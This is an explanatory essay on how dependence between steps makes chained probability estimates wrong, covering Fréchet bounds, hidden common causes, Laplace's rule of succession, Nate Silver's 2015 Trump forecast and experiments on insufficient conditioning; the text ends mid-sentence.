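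A small correlation late in a chain can be close to the maximum possible. Suppose that nineteen steps, each with a conditional probability of 0.9, come before a twentieth step with an unconditional probability of 0.9. The chance of getting through the first nineteen is 13.5 percent. A correlation of 0.1 between getting through those steps and succeeding at the twentieth would raise the twentieth step's probability from 0.90 to 0.976. A correlation of about 0.13 would make it practically certain, and is the largest possible because a probability can't exceed 1.

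Lin and colleagues also derive a simple limit on the error. Each gap in their sum is multiplied by probabilities, which are at most 1, so the error can't exceed the sum of the gaps' absolute values. For the three-day fête, that limit is 0.10 + 0.15, or 25 percentage points, while the actual error is 13.3 points. The limit is less useful for long chains, though the exact sum remains correct at any length. In a 20-step example with probabilities of 0.9, the limit passes 100 percentage points, the most two probabilities can differ by, once the correlations reach about 0.13.

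### The largest possible error

An estimator who knows the unconditional probabilities but nothing about the links between the steps can still put limits on the joint probability. All the steps can't succeed more often than the least likely one does, so the joint probability is at most the smallest p. The lower limit comes from adding up the chances of failure. If six steps each fail 10 percent of the time, at least one of them fails at most 60 percent of the time, so all six succeed at least 40 percent of the time. In general:

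max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ joint probability ≤ the smallest p

These limits are the *Fréchet bounds*, named after Maurice Fréchet. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that nobody can tighten either bound without further information, because for any set of unconditional probabilities, the joint probability equals each bound under some pattern of dependence. It equals the upper bound when success at the least likely step guarantees success at all the others. If the steps are equally likely to succeed, they then all succeed together or all fail together.

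With n equal steps, the product is pⁿ and the upper bound is p, so the product can be too low by a factor of at most 1/pⁿ⁻¹. The table shows the possible range for six equal steps (arithmetic for illustration):

| Each step p | Chained product | Lowest possible joint | Highest possible joint | Greatest understatement factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.6% | 0% | 50% | 32 |
| 0.70 | 11.8% | 0% | 70% | 5.9 |
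| 0.80 | 26.2% | 0% | 80% | 3.1 |
| 0.90 | 53.1% | 40% | 90% | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 73.5% | 70% | 95% | 1.3 |

Ignoring dependence matters most when the steps have moderate probabilities. If each of six steps has an unconditional probability of 0.95, even perfect dependence makes the product too low by a factor of only 1.3. Hedging each step down to 0.80 causes a larger error, making the product too low by a factor of 2.8. If each step has a probability of 0.5, hedging toward one half changes nothing, but dependence could make the correct answer as much as 32 times the product.

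Which step probabilities produce the largest error depends partly on whether the error is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. For six equally likely steps, the shortfall in points peaks at about 58, when each step has a probability of about 70 percent. At lower step probabilities, the shortfall in points shrinks, but the ratio of the true probability to the product keeps growing. Six steps at 20 percent each multiply to 0.0064 percent, but if they all depended entirely on the same event, they would succeed together 20 percent of the time, which is more than 3,000 times as often.

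Dependence can't make the product far too low when one step is unlikely and the several others are likely, provided that the unlikely step's unconditional probability is right. For example, five steps at 0.95 and one at 0.10 multiply to 7.7 percent. The true probability is at most 10 percent, so the product is too low by a factor of at most 1.3. In general, this factor is at most 1 divided by the product of the probabilities of every step except the least likely.

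The upper bound shows how much an estimator could gain by asking about dependence, but it shouldn't be treated as a likely answer. She still has to estimate q to find out how much of the possible error is real.

### When the product is certain to be too low

If q is at least as large as p at every step, every ratio q/p in the understatement factor is at least 1, so the chained product can't be too high. If q is also larger than p at one or more steps, the product is too low. An estimator can often apply this test before she has exact numbers by asking, at each step, whether the success of all the earlier steps would make her more or less confident that this one will succeed.

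The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, three steps might each have an unconditional probability of 1/2, but success at the first lowers the probability of the second to 0.4, and success at both makes the third certain. The joint probability is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 1, or 20 percent. Multiplying the unconditional probabilities gives 12.5 percent, which is too low even though q is below p at the second step.

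A stronger property, *positive association*, guarantees the condition whatever the order of the steps. Events are positively associated if any two quantities that never fall when more of the events happen have a correlation of zero or more. "All the earlier steps succeeded" is such a quantity, and so is "the next step succeeds", so every ρₖ is at least zero. *Hyperbolicity and stable polynomials in combinatorics and probability* (2012) sets out this property alongside several other definitions of positive and negative dependence.

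All definitions of positive dependence agree for a pair of yes-or-no variables, according to *A note on incorrect inferences in non-binary qualitative probabilistic networks* (2022), so the choice of definition doesn't matter for two steps. With three steps the definitions can disagree, and the product can be too high even when every pair of steps is positively correlated.

### Positive correlation between pairs is not enough

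Two fair coins, A and B, are tossed, and C is the event that exactly one lands heads. C has a probability of 1/2, and knowing how only one of the coins landed doesn't change that, so any two of the events "A heads", "B heads" and C are independent. But all three can't happen together, since two heads rule out C. Multiplying their probabilities gives 12.5 percent, while the correct joint probability is zero. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, credit Bernstein with one of the earliest examples of three events that are independent in pairs but not as a group.

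Every pair becomes positively correlated if the events follow the two-coin rule with probability 0.9 and a single coin flip determines all three with probability 0.1. Each event still has a probability of 1/2. Any two now happen together with probability 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 27.5 percent, which is a correlation of 0.1 by the two-step formula. All three happen together only when the single coin flip determines them and lands heads, so their joint probability is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percent. The product of the individual probabilities is 12.5 percent, which is too high by a factor of 2.5.

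*Geometrical representation and dependence structure of three-dimensional Bernoulli distributions* (Fontana and Semeraro, 2025) shows that every joint distribution of three equally likely events is a mixture of a few extreme ones. When each event has a probability of 1/2, there are six extreme distributions. The two ingredients, the two-coin rule and the case in which all three events coincide, are among them.

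The chain rule shows where the estimate fails. Given A, the probability of B is 0.55, slightly above 1/2. Given both A and B, the probability of C is 0.05/0.275, or about 0.18. The correlation between C and "A and B both happened" is about −0.39, even though C is positively correlated with A and B separately. This is why the closed form uses the correlation between a step and the success of *all* earlier steps. An estimator who checked her steps two at a time would find mild positive dependence between every pair and wrongly conclude that her product was too low. Something similar could happen if a project needs money from three funders and the third prefers to join when there is exactly one other backer.

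The lowest joint probability that these pairs allow is 5 percent. Event A happens 50 percent of the time, and it coincides with B 27.5 percent of the time and with C 27.5 percent of the time. These add up to 55 percent, so all three events must happen together at least 5 percent of the time. The same reasoning shows how strong the correlations between pairs must be to guarantee that the product isn't too high. For three events with probabilities of 1/2, a correlation of at least 0.25 in every pair is enough, because the joint probability is then at least 12.5 percent, which is the product. For three steps at 0.9, a correlation of 0.05 is enough, and even without any correlation the joint probability is at least 72.0 percent, against a product of 72.9 percent. The problem is therefore serious for moderately likely steps with weak correlations, and nearly harmless for three very likely steps.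 It can be larger in longer chains. By a result of Ramachandra and Natarajan, six pairwise independent steps at 0.9 can have a joint probability as low as 45 percent, while the product is 53 percent.

The probabilities that pairs of steps succeed together may show the direction of the error without showing its size. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example with three steps that each have a 60 percent chance of success, in which any two succeed together 46.5 percent of the time. Multiplying the three single-step probabilities gives 21.6 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to these figures gives a joint probability of 39.2 percent, but any value from 33.0 to 46.5 percent is consistent with them. The product is therefore too low by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.2. Collecting more data on single steps and pairs can't narrow this range, because every value in it is consistent with the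 same single-step and pair probabilities.

Data on how often three steps succeed together can raise the joint success rate that an estimator can guarantee. For a four-stage system, Bhardwaj and colleagues first used only the success rates of single stages and pairs, which guaranteed a joint success rate of at least 24.6 percent. Adding the rates at which three stages succeeded together raised that minimum to 41.2 percent. Without such records, an estimator has to judge q directly.

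### Negative dependence makes the product too high

One coin can also decide two steps in opposite ways. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the product is 1/4, but they never both succeed. Less extreme cases arise whenever steps need the same limited resources or conditions that rarely occur together. Suppose the fête's organiser wants a dry Sunday with enough wind to fly kites. Sundays are dry 70 percent of the time and windy 40 percent of the time, but wind often brings rain, so only 20 percent of Sundays are both dry and windy. The product is 28 percent, the correlation is about −0.36, and the understatement factor is 0.71.

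Positive and negative dependence can occur in the same chain. If the fête also needs a dry Saturday, and Saturday's weather gives no further information about Sunday's wind, the correct joint probability is 0.70 × 0.80 × (0.20/0.70), or 16 percent. Multiplying the unconditional probabilities gives 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.40, or 19.6 percent. The tendency of dry days to cluster makes the product too low by a factor of 1.14, but the negative dependence between dryness and wind more than cancels this. (All these figures are illustrative.) Finding one pair of steps that reinforce each other therefore does not prove that the whole product is too low.

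When the steps are very likely, negative dependence can't lower the probability that all of them succeed far below the product. Six steps at 0.95 multiply to 73.5 percent, and the lower Fréchet bound, reached if no two steps ever fail together, is 70 percent. At 0.8 the lower bound is zero. The steps in a large group also can't all be strongly negatively correlated with one another. Two events can be perfect opposites, but a third can't be the opposite of both. If n equally likely steps all have the same correlation with one another, that correlation can't be below −1/(n − 1), which is −0.2 for six steps, because otherwise the variance of the number of successes would be negative. Positive correlations can be as high as 1 for every pair. As the coin examples show, though, the product can be far off even when the correlations between pairs are weak.

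Defining the steps differently sometimes removes the conflict. Lin and colleagues consider counting a step as a success only if the whole task can still succeed afterwards. In the example of the opposite steps, the first step then never succeeds, because heads makes the second step fail. Its probability is zero, so the product is also zero, which is now correct. The drawback is that deciding whether a step has succeeded requires judging the prospects of everything after it, which is most of the work that splitting the problem into steps was meant to save. The stricter definition also doesn't change the single-coin example, where both steps still have a probability of 1/2 and their product is still half the correct answer.

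## How one hidden common cause links all the steps

Two steps can be dependent even when neither influences the other. Suppose the organiser of a village fête needs to borrow a trailer from each of six farmers. The farmers don't discuss it, so no farmer's answer affects another's. But all six need their trailers until the harvest is in, and the organiser doesn't know whether it will be in by the day of the fête. If the first farmer says yes, the harvest is probably early, so the organiser has reason to expect the other five to say yes too.

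An unknown fact that raises or lowers the chance of several steps together is a *common cause*. It can be something that has already happened. If the harvest finished yesterday and the organiser hasn't heard, the six answers are still dependent given what she knows. For a neighbour who has heard, they are independent, so he can correctly multiply their probabilities.

### Two possible worlds

Suppose there is an even chance that the harvest will be in. If it is, each farmer has a 90 percent chance of lending a trailer, and if it isn't, each has a 10 percent chance. Each farmer's unconditional probability of lending one is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50 percent, and multiplying that probability for six farmers gives 1.6 percent.

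To get the correct answer, we multiply within each world and then average the two results:

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 0.5 × 0.531441 + 0.5 × 0.000001 = 26.6 percent

Multiplying the six probabilities gives an answer that is too low by a factor of 17, even though each probability is correct for its own step. The highest possible probability that six such steps all succeed, called the upper Fréchet bound, is 50 percent, and this one unknown fact raises the answer more than halfway to that limit. (The calculations here with trailers and shared success rates are only illustrative.)

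The chain rule gives the same 26.6 percent. Each yes multiplies the odds that the harvest is in by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and the chance of the next yes rises accordingly:

| Farmers who have said yes | Chance that the harvest is in | Chance that the next farmer says yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.500 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.820 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 0.890 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.899 |
| 4 | 99.98% | 0.900 |
| 5 | 99.998% | 0.900 |

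After the first yes, the organiser has learned most of what there is to learn. If she still writes 0.5 for every farmer, she makes nearly the same error five times.

The world with a late harvest contributes almost nothing to the 26.6 percent. The answer is therefore very close to the chance that the harvest is in, multiplied by the 53 percent chance of six trailers if it is. When the favourable world is unlikely, the product can be far too low:

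| Chance that the harvest is in | Unconditional p for each farmer | Chained product | Correct answer | Understatement factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.0034% | 5.3% | about 1,560 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.6% | 26.6% | 17 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 30.4% | 47.8% | 1.6 |

A common cause can matter even when its effect on each step is small. If early and late harvests were equally likely, and each farmer's chance were 60 percent with an early harvest and 40 percent with a late one, the correlation between any two answers would be only 0.04. The correct answer would still be 2.5 percent, which is 1.6 times the product.

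For two steps there is a simple general formula. Let β be the probability that the hidden fact is true. The first step has probability a₁ if it is true and b₁ if it is false, and the second has a₂ and b₂. Subtracting the product of the unconditional probabilities from the joint probability leaves:

shortfall = β(1 − β)(a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂)

*ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on getting reliable probabilities from language models, proves a version in which b is always 1 − a, as it is for the trailers. The shortfall is positive if the hidden fact moves both steps in the same direction and negative if it helps one step and hurts the other. Suppose the organiser also needs farmhands to put up a tent. They leave the village once the harvest is over, so their chance of helping is 10 percent after an early harvest and 90 percent otherwise. The chance of getting both a given trailer and the farmhands is then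 9 percent, while multiplying their separate chances gives 25 percent.

### A shared success rate that could be anything

The organiser might think that two worlds are too few, because the farmers' willingness to lend could lie anywhere on a scale, depending on the harvest, the price of fuel and how last year's fête went. Let θ be the success rate that all the steps share. If she knew θ, the steps would be independent and the chance of all n steps succeeding would be θⁿ. Since she doesn't, the joint probability is the average of θⁿ over the values that θ might have.

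Suppose she considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely (a *uniform* distribution). The average of θ is one half, so each step again has an unconditional probability of 50 percent. The average of θⁿ is the integral of θⁿ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n+1). For six steps that is 1/7, or 14.3 percent. Multiplying the six unconditional probabilities gives 1.6 percent, which is too low by a factor of about 9.

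The result also follows without calculus. Pick a point at random on a line from 0 to 1 and call its position θ. Then pick n more points the same way, and count each as a success if it lands below θ, which happens with probability θ. All n succeed exactly when the first point is the highest of the n+1. Each point is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance is 1/(n+1).

We find each step's conditional probability by dividing the chance that the first k+1 steps all succeed by the chance that the first k do. This gives (k+1)/(k+2), so the six steps have conditional probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 and 6/7. Their product is 1/7, because each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it.

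Pierre-Simon Laplace derived this sequence in the 18th century as part of a more general formula called the *rule of succession*. After s successes in n trials, the rule puts the chance of another success at (s+1)/(n+2), which is the success rate after adding one success and one failure to the record. Laplace applied it to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He added that the chance is far greater for anyone who understands why the sun rises, because the rule assumes that we know only the record of successes and failures.

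The joint probability falls slowly as the chain grows, because a long run of successes is evidence that the shared rate is high. It is 9.1 percent for ten steps and 4.8 percent for twenty, while the product for twenty steps is one in a million.

### When the shared rate is probably high

Many arguments consist of steps that each look likely. A *Beta distribution* can describe an estimator who thinks that θ is probably high but isn't sure. It has two positive parameters, a and b, which act like an imaginary record of a successes and b failures. The unconditional probability of each step is a/(a+b). After k real successes, the conditional probability of the next step is (a+k)/(a+b+k), so the joint probability is:

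E[θⁿ] = a/(a+b) × (a+1)/(a+b+1) × … × (a+n−1)/(a+b+n−1)

E here means the average over the possible values of θ. The uniform distribution is Beta(1,1).

If the shared rate follows a Beta(4,1) distribution, each step has an unconditional probability of 0.8, and there is only a 6 percent chance that the shared rate is below one half. The probability of all six steps happening is 4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 × 8/9 × 9/10, which cancels to 4/10, or 40 percent. Multiplying six probabilities of 0.8 gives 26 percent.

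How far the two answers differ depends on how sure the estimator is of the shared rate. Each row below has six steps with an unconditional probability of 0.8:

| Imaginary record (a, b) | Correlation between any two steps | Correct answer | Understatement factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.50 | 59% | 2.3 |
| 4, 1 | 0.17 | 40% | 1.5 |
| 8, 2 | 0.09 | 34% | 1.3 |
| 40, 10 | 0.02 | 28% | 1.1 |

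The correlation between steps is 1/(a+b+1), so someone whose estimate of 0.8 is based on the equivalent of fifty past cases can almost ignore it. Someone with little more than a hunch that steps of this kind usually succeed should expect the joint probability to be noticeably higher than the product.

### Why the product can't be too high when the steps share a rate

Whatever distribution θ has, the joint probability is at least as large as the product of the unconditional probabilities:

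E[θⁿ] ≥ (E[θ])ⁿ

This is a case of *Jensen's inequality*. For two or more steps, the graph of θⁿ between 0 and 1 curves upward, so it never falls below a straight line that touches it at one point. Take the line that touches it at the average value of θ, which we can call μ:

θⁿ ≥ μⁿ + nμⁿ⁻¹(θ − μ)

Averaging both sides over the possible values of θ removes the last term, because the average of θ − μ is zero, and leaves μⁿ. The two sides are equal only if the estimator knows θ for certain. For two steps, the gap is exactly the variance of θ, which for a uniform distribution is 1/12, the difference between the correct 1/3 and the product, 1/4.

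The steps have to share the same unknown rate. If the organiser thought each farmer's rate was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of six trailers would be 1 in 64 if the rates were separate and independent, but 1 in 7 if all the farmers shared one rate. She is equally unsure about each farmer in both cases, so her confidence in a single step can't be used to tell which answer is right.

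The steps also don't need equal probabilities. Suppose they are independent once the hidden quantity is known, and that raising this quantity never makes any step less likely. Each success then shifts the estimator's beliefs toward higher values, so the next step's probability given the earlier successes can't be below its unconditional probability. These conditions rule out cases like the one with two coins, in which pairs of steps are positively correlated but the product is still too high.

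*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, applies the inequality to repeated runs of the same agent. The runs may share a prompt template, cache state or task difficulty. The paper shows that such hidden variation raises the chance that every run succeeds and lowers the chance that at least one does. If the runs share a success rate drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, six runs include at least one success 86 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for independent runs with the same average rate.

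### Nate Silver's six stages

Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, published "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom" in August 2015. A later version of Yudkowsky's text, *Multiple stage fallacy*, lists the stages: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation, and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance of getting through each stage, so his forecast of about 2 percent was an upper limit.

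One possible common cause is the firmness of Trump's support among Republican voters, which was unclear in August 2015. If that support was firm, he was more likely to survive the scrutiny, win early states and collect delegates. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, criticise Silver for leaving out this kind of link, in which the factors that help a candidate win one stage also help him win others. They also describe momentum, where winning one stage helps a candidate win the next. The model with a shared success rate includes the first kind of link but not momentum.

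If Trump's rate of surviving each stage was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, his chance of surviving all six was 14 percent at the start. After he survived four, his chance of surviving the last two was 5/6 × 6/7 = 5/7, or 71 percent. That is close to the market price of about 75 percent and far above the 25 percent implied by Silver's figures.

Betting odds allow two earlier comparisons. On 6 August 2015, according to The Washington Times (2015), the betting site Bovada offered 7/1 on Trump, which corresponds to 12.5 percent. SBC News' *Bookmakers cold on Trump Republican primary candidacy* (2015) reported 8/1 from British bookmakers four days later, or about 11 percent. Both figures are somewhat too high, because they include the bookmaker's margin. Less than three weeks before the Iowa caucuses, as The Week's *Donald Trump is now the betting markets' favorite* reported, Betfair's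 odds put him at 34 percent. The table counts the first two stages as finished by then, which is a judgement call:

| Stages survived | Independent stages at 50% | Uniform shared rate | Betting or prediction markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, August 2015 | 1.6% | 14% | 11 to 12.5% |
| Two, January 2016 | 6% | 43% | 34% |
| Four, March 2016 | 25% | 71% | about 75% |

The uniform model does surprisingly well given that its only information about Trump is the number of stages he had survived. Silver's own forecasts also rose faster than his stage probabilities implied. According to Morris (2016) in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, Silver was giving Trump 12 or 13 percent in early January, about twice the 6 percent in the table.

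The close match in March depends partly on the date chosen. Rothschild (2016), in *The prediction markets were right about Tuesday's primaries*, reports that an average of the markets rose from 74 to 80 percent on 15 March alone. On one exchange, PredictIt, Trump's chance fell from 67 to 44 percent in the week to 1 April, according to Athavaley (2016), in *Trump's probability of winning nomination drops*. He hadn't failed a stage that week, so the uniform model would have stayed at 71 percent. But even 44 percent was well above 25 percent.

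Traders also knew much more than how many stages Trump had survived. Rothschild points out that John Kasich's victory in Ohio denied Trump some delegates but kept a third candidate in the race, which split the vote against Trump. Also, 16 of the 80 percentage points came from the chance that Trump would fall short on the convention's first ballot and win later. If falling short counts as failing the delegate stage, the market's figure for surviving both remaining stages was closer to 64 percent.

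### Whether 2 percent was too low

The market price in March is evidence about Trump's chance of surviving the last two stages, given that he had survived the first four. It is much weaker evidence about whether 2 percent was a bad forecast in August. Even if the right probability for the last two stages was 75 percent, an overall chance of 2 percent would still have been correct if the right probability for the first four together was 2.7 percent, instead of the 6.25 percent that Silver's figures gave.

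An illustrative model with two cases shows how this could happen. Suppose there was a 4 percent chance that Trump was an exceptionally strong candidate, who would pass each of the six stages with 90 percent probability. Otherwise, his chance at each stage was 20 percent. His initial chance of winning the nomination is then 2.1 percent. After four successes, he is almost certainly a strong candidate, and his chance of surviving the last two stages is 77 percent. Judged before the first stage, his chance of passing any given stage is only 23 percent. Silver's total could therefore have been about right even though his 50 percent per stage was too high for the early stages and too low for the late ones.

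Yudkowsky allows for this possibility, writing that a low initial probability "might not have been crazy". The bookmakers' odds are some evidence that 2 percent was too low even in August, but the bookmakers also considered Trump an outsider.

Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam make a different argument against the 2 percent. Every candidate had to attract attention, withstand scrutiny and collect delegates. If each of the 17 had a 2 percent chance, the chances would add up to only 34 percent, but the party was almost certain to nominate one of them. Equal chances would have given each candidate about 6 percent, and Trump was leading the polls. This shows that the same six coin flips can't describe every candidate. But Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam concede that some of the stages seem specific to Trump, and Silver could have answered that the other candidates faced easier ones.

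Peter Bruce, in Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*, adds that the choice of six stages was arbitrary. Going from four stages to seven lowers the answer from 20 to 12.5 percent under the uniform model and from 6.3 to 0.8 percent with independent coin flips, so the number of stages matters less under the uniform model. Bruce also notes that success at one stage of a campaign can lower the chance of success at the next, so the direction of the dependence needs to be argued for in each case.

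Silver explained his error in a May 2016 essay, "How I Acted Like a Pundit and Screwed Up on Donald Trump". As Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* summarises it, he thought most of the problem may have been that the early forecasts didn't come from a statistical model. He also said there were too few past cases to justify such a low probability, and warned against overcorrecting after one surprise. None of the five points in the summary is about dependence between the stages. A few days before the essay, he had told CNN that it was fair to be sceptical early on, according to The Washington Times (2016).

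In the same essay Silver used the rule of succession, but applied it to candidates instead of stages. A reader commenting under Wang (2016), *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, explains that Silver counted either six or eight earlier candidates comparable to Trump, who had all lost. Starting from a uniform distribution, the rule gives the next such candidate a chance of 1/8 or 1/10, which roughly matches the 10 to 12 percent that Silver said he should have started from. The reader adds that with about 16 candidates in the race, Silver could just as well have started from an average of 1/16. With Beta(1,15), which has that average, eight losses lower the chance to 1/24, or about 4 percent. So the rule can justify quite different starting forecasts, depending on what we assume before counting cases.

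Sam Wang, a Princeton neuroscientist who runs the rival forecasting site Princeton Election Consortium, doubts that Silver would have revised his number if Trump had lost. He blames the error on judgement, not arithmetic. His article *Did data journalism lose* argues that FiveThirtyEight committed itself to a wrong theory and that analysts have to keep their biases out of their work. He thinks Trump might still have been a passing fad in July 2015, but that his nomination was nearly inevitable by early February. If Wang is right, a better treatment of the dependence between the steps in August would not have prevented Silver's mistake, which was to ignore evidence that arrived in the following months.

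It is also a single case, and Yudkowsky chose it after seeing how the race was going. If Trump had dropped out during the first stage, few people would remember the forecast. Silver had earlier criticised experts for dismissing Herman Cain, a candidate for the 2012 nomination, and Cain withdrew a month later. Kaufman replied to Yudkowsky that it would take many more examples to find out whether estimating stage by stage tends to help or hurt.

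## Conditioning too little, and the two errors together

An estimator can know that each probability should assume the earlier steps succeeded and still adjust too little. Suppose the organiser of the village fête starts with a probability of 0.70 for a dry Sunday and realises that a dry Saturday should raise it. If the correct figure is 0.80 and she stops at 0.75, she has made only half the necessary adjustment.

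A simple model puts the stated probability part of the way from the unconditional probability p to the conditional probability q:

s = p + λ(q − p)

Here λ is the share of the correct adjustment that the estimator makes. It is 0 if she ignores the earlier steps and 1 if she conditions on them fully.

Take the earlier example of six steps with a uniform shared success rate, where every unconditional probability is 1/2 and the correct conditional ones are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 and 6/7. Moving halfway gives 1/2, 7/12, 5/8, 13/20, 2/3 and 19/28, which multiply to 5.4 percent. The table shows other values of λ (arithmetic for illustration):

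| Share of the adjustment made, λ | Stated for the sixth step | Chained product | Understatement factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.6% | 9.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 3.0% | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 5.4% | 2.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.77 | 9.0% | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 11.9% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 14.3% | 1.0 |

The error is smaller when the steps are already likely. In one of the earlier Beta examples, the unconditional probabilities are 0.8 and the conditional ones rise from 0.8 to 0.9, so moving halfway gives 32.5 percent instead of the correct 40 percent. The error is much larger in long chains. With twenty steps and the uniform shared rate, someone who moves halfway never states a probability above 0.75, and her product is 0.05 percent instead of the correct 4.8 percent.

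In the model, she falls short by the same proportion at every step. She might instead treat each imagined success as half a real one. Under the rule of succession, her six probabilities would then be 1/2, 3/5, 2/3, 5/7, 3/4 and 7/9, which multiply to 1/12, or 8.3 percent. Her probabilities keep rising toward 1, so for twenty steps her product is too low by a factor of only 4, compared with about 100 for the estimator who always moves halfway.

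### Imagined successes and real ones

Yudkowsky tentatively suggests that people adjust too little because an imagined surprise moves them less than a real one. He says this may be "some sort of reverse hindsight bias".

In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) tested the difference between supposing something and learning it. They asked Princeton undergraduates for the probability that Bill Clinton had won, or had lost, a particular swing state in the 1992 election. One group had no other information. Another group supposed that he had got the same result in a second state. A third watched the experimenter look up the real result in the second state. The average answers were 51 percent with no other information, 53 percent after supposing and 64 percent after learning.

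If the answers after learning are the standard, the students who only supposed a result made about 15 percent of the adjustment. In the six-step example above, an estimator with λ = 0.15 would get 2.3 percent, barely more than if she had ignored the earlier steps. But the 15 percent is rough, because each group had only twenty people and the difference between 51 and 53 percent could easily be chance. Each student in the learning group also saw five real results, so by the later questions that group knew more than the others had been asked to suppose.

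The same paper reports two experiments with decks of cards, whose cards each showed an animal and a colour. Students saw the deck and drew a card. They then either saw or supposed that it was green, for example, and estimated the chance that it showed a dog. Those who supposed the colour missed the correct probability by an average of 16 percentage points in one experiment and 21 in the other, compared with 9 and 13 for those who saw it. But in one of the two experiments, the students who supposed gave *more* extreme answers than those who saw. So supposing made people less accurate in all three experiments, but only the election experiment clearly shows that they adjusted their estimates too little.

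A gap between imagining and learning could also arise because people who learn a fact change their estimates too much. People who read the actual result of an experiment think it more likely to replicate than people who only imagine getting that result. Psychologists regard this as a form of hindsight bias, which means the error is made by the people who know the result. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that a 608-participant repeat of the original 1977 study also found the effect. In the election experiment, however, Zhao and colleagues checked the answers against what happened and found that the students who learned a result were closer to the truth. Those who supposed one did no better than if they had answered 50 percent every time.

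Voting experiments give more support to Yudkowsky's explanation. Suppose a committee of three wins a prize if its majority names the colour of a hidden ball, which is red or blue. Two of the members are computers, one that always votes red and one that knows the colour and votes for it. The third member, a person, affects the result only if the computers disagree, which happens only if the ball is blue. She should therefore vote blue, even if she has some reason to think the ball is red.

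In an experiment that required this kind of reasoning, Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, found that between 50 and 80 percent of people failed to vote optimally, depending on the feedback they received. Most of the trouble came from drawing conclusions from an event that had not yet happened, which people found harder than drawing them from one that had. According to their 2012 draft, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, the mistake persisted despite practice and hints about when a vote matters.

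Estimating a chain may be harder still because the estimator usually follows only the branch in which every step succeeds. *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2023) distinguishes hypothetical thinking, which means updating on information one has not yet received, from contrast reasoning, which means comparing the different things one might learn. Working down a list of steps requires the estimator to think hypothetically, but nothing prompts her to ask how her answer would differ if the earlier steps had failed.

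### Early successes as evidence for someone else's view

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a different explanation. Its author, who is 75 percent confident that the post's claims are largely correct, argues that people usually estimate a chain like this because someone else thinks the outcome is likely. If the early steps succeed, that is evidence against the estimator's view of the world and for rival views on which those steps were more likely. But the estimator may not know how those rival views work, which makes it hard to use them to judge the next step.

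The post compares her to a trader who loses money on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday he should hesitate to bet against the market price of Boeing. His losses have taught him that the market tends to be right when he disagrees with it, even though his reasons for the four trades may be unrelated. Similarly, imagining that three steps have succeeded should make the estimator defer more to people who expected them to succeed, even if she can't think of any link between those steps and the fourth.

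This is a case of a hidden common cause, where the unknown fact is which view is right. Suppose each of six steps has a 50 percent chance of success on the estimator's own view and a 90 percent chance on a rival view, which she thinks is 10 percent likely to be right. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the rival view by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so she should give it 39 percent after three successes and 68 percent after five. The chance that all six steps succeed is 0.1 × 0.9⁶ + 0.9 × 0.5⁶, or 6.7 percent, compared with 1.6 percent on her own view alone. She can condition correctly without understanding the reasons behind the rival view, provided that she knows its probabilities and has decided how much she trusts them.

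How much she should defer depends on what the rival predicted. If both views gave the first three steps 90 percent, success at those steps is no evidence for either. When the early steps are uncontroversial, most of the adjustment has to wait until the views diverge. The market in the analogy also has a long record of pricing shares well, which a trader who loses three times has reason to remember. A rival forecaster of unprecedented events may have no such record. *Multiple stages of fallacy* calls this the biggest factor behind the multiple-stage fallacy, but it gives no measurement that separates it from other causes of insufficient adjustment.

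The post also describes a closely related problem within a single person's view. People judge many different steps using the same general assumptions, such as that incentives are powerful or that many things change discontinuously. If a step succeeds unexpectedly, the assumption behind the forecast may be wrong, in which case the later forecasts should change too. The post says that people tend to revise only the particular fact they have imagined, not the assumption. It cites, as weak evidence, correlations among the probabilities that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave to different steps.

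### What logical inductors learn

The post supports its argument with a theorem about idealised reasoners called logical inductors. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues define them by analogy with a stock market in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). A reasoner gives every logical statement a probability and revises it day by day. Each probability is the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if, very roughly, no trading strategy that a computer can run reasonably fast could make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

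Suppose a fast computer program produces an endless list of statements that could all be true together. By the theorem, a logical inductor's probability for the next statement, given all the earlier ones, approaches 1 as the list goes on. This holds whatever the unconditional probabilities are, and even if no statement on the list logically implies another.

The proof combines two results from *Logical Induction* (2016):

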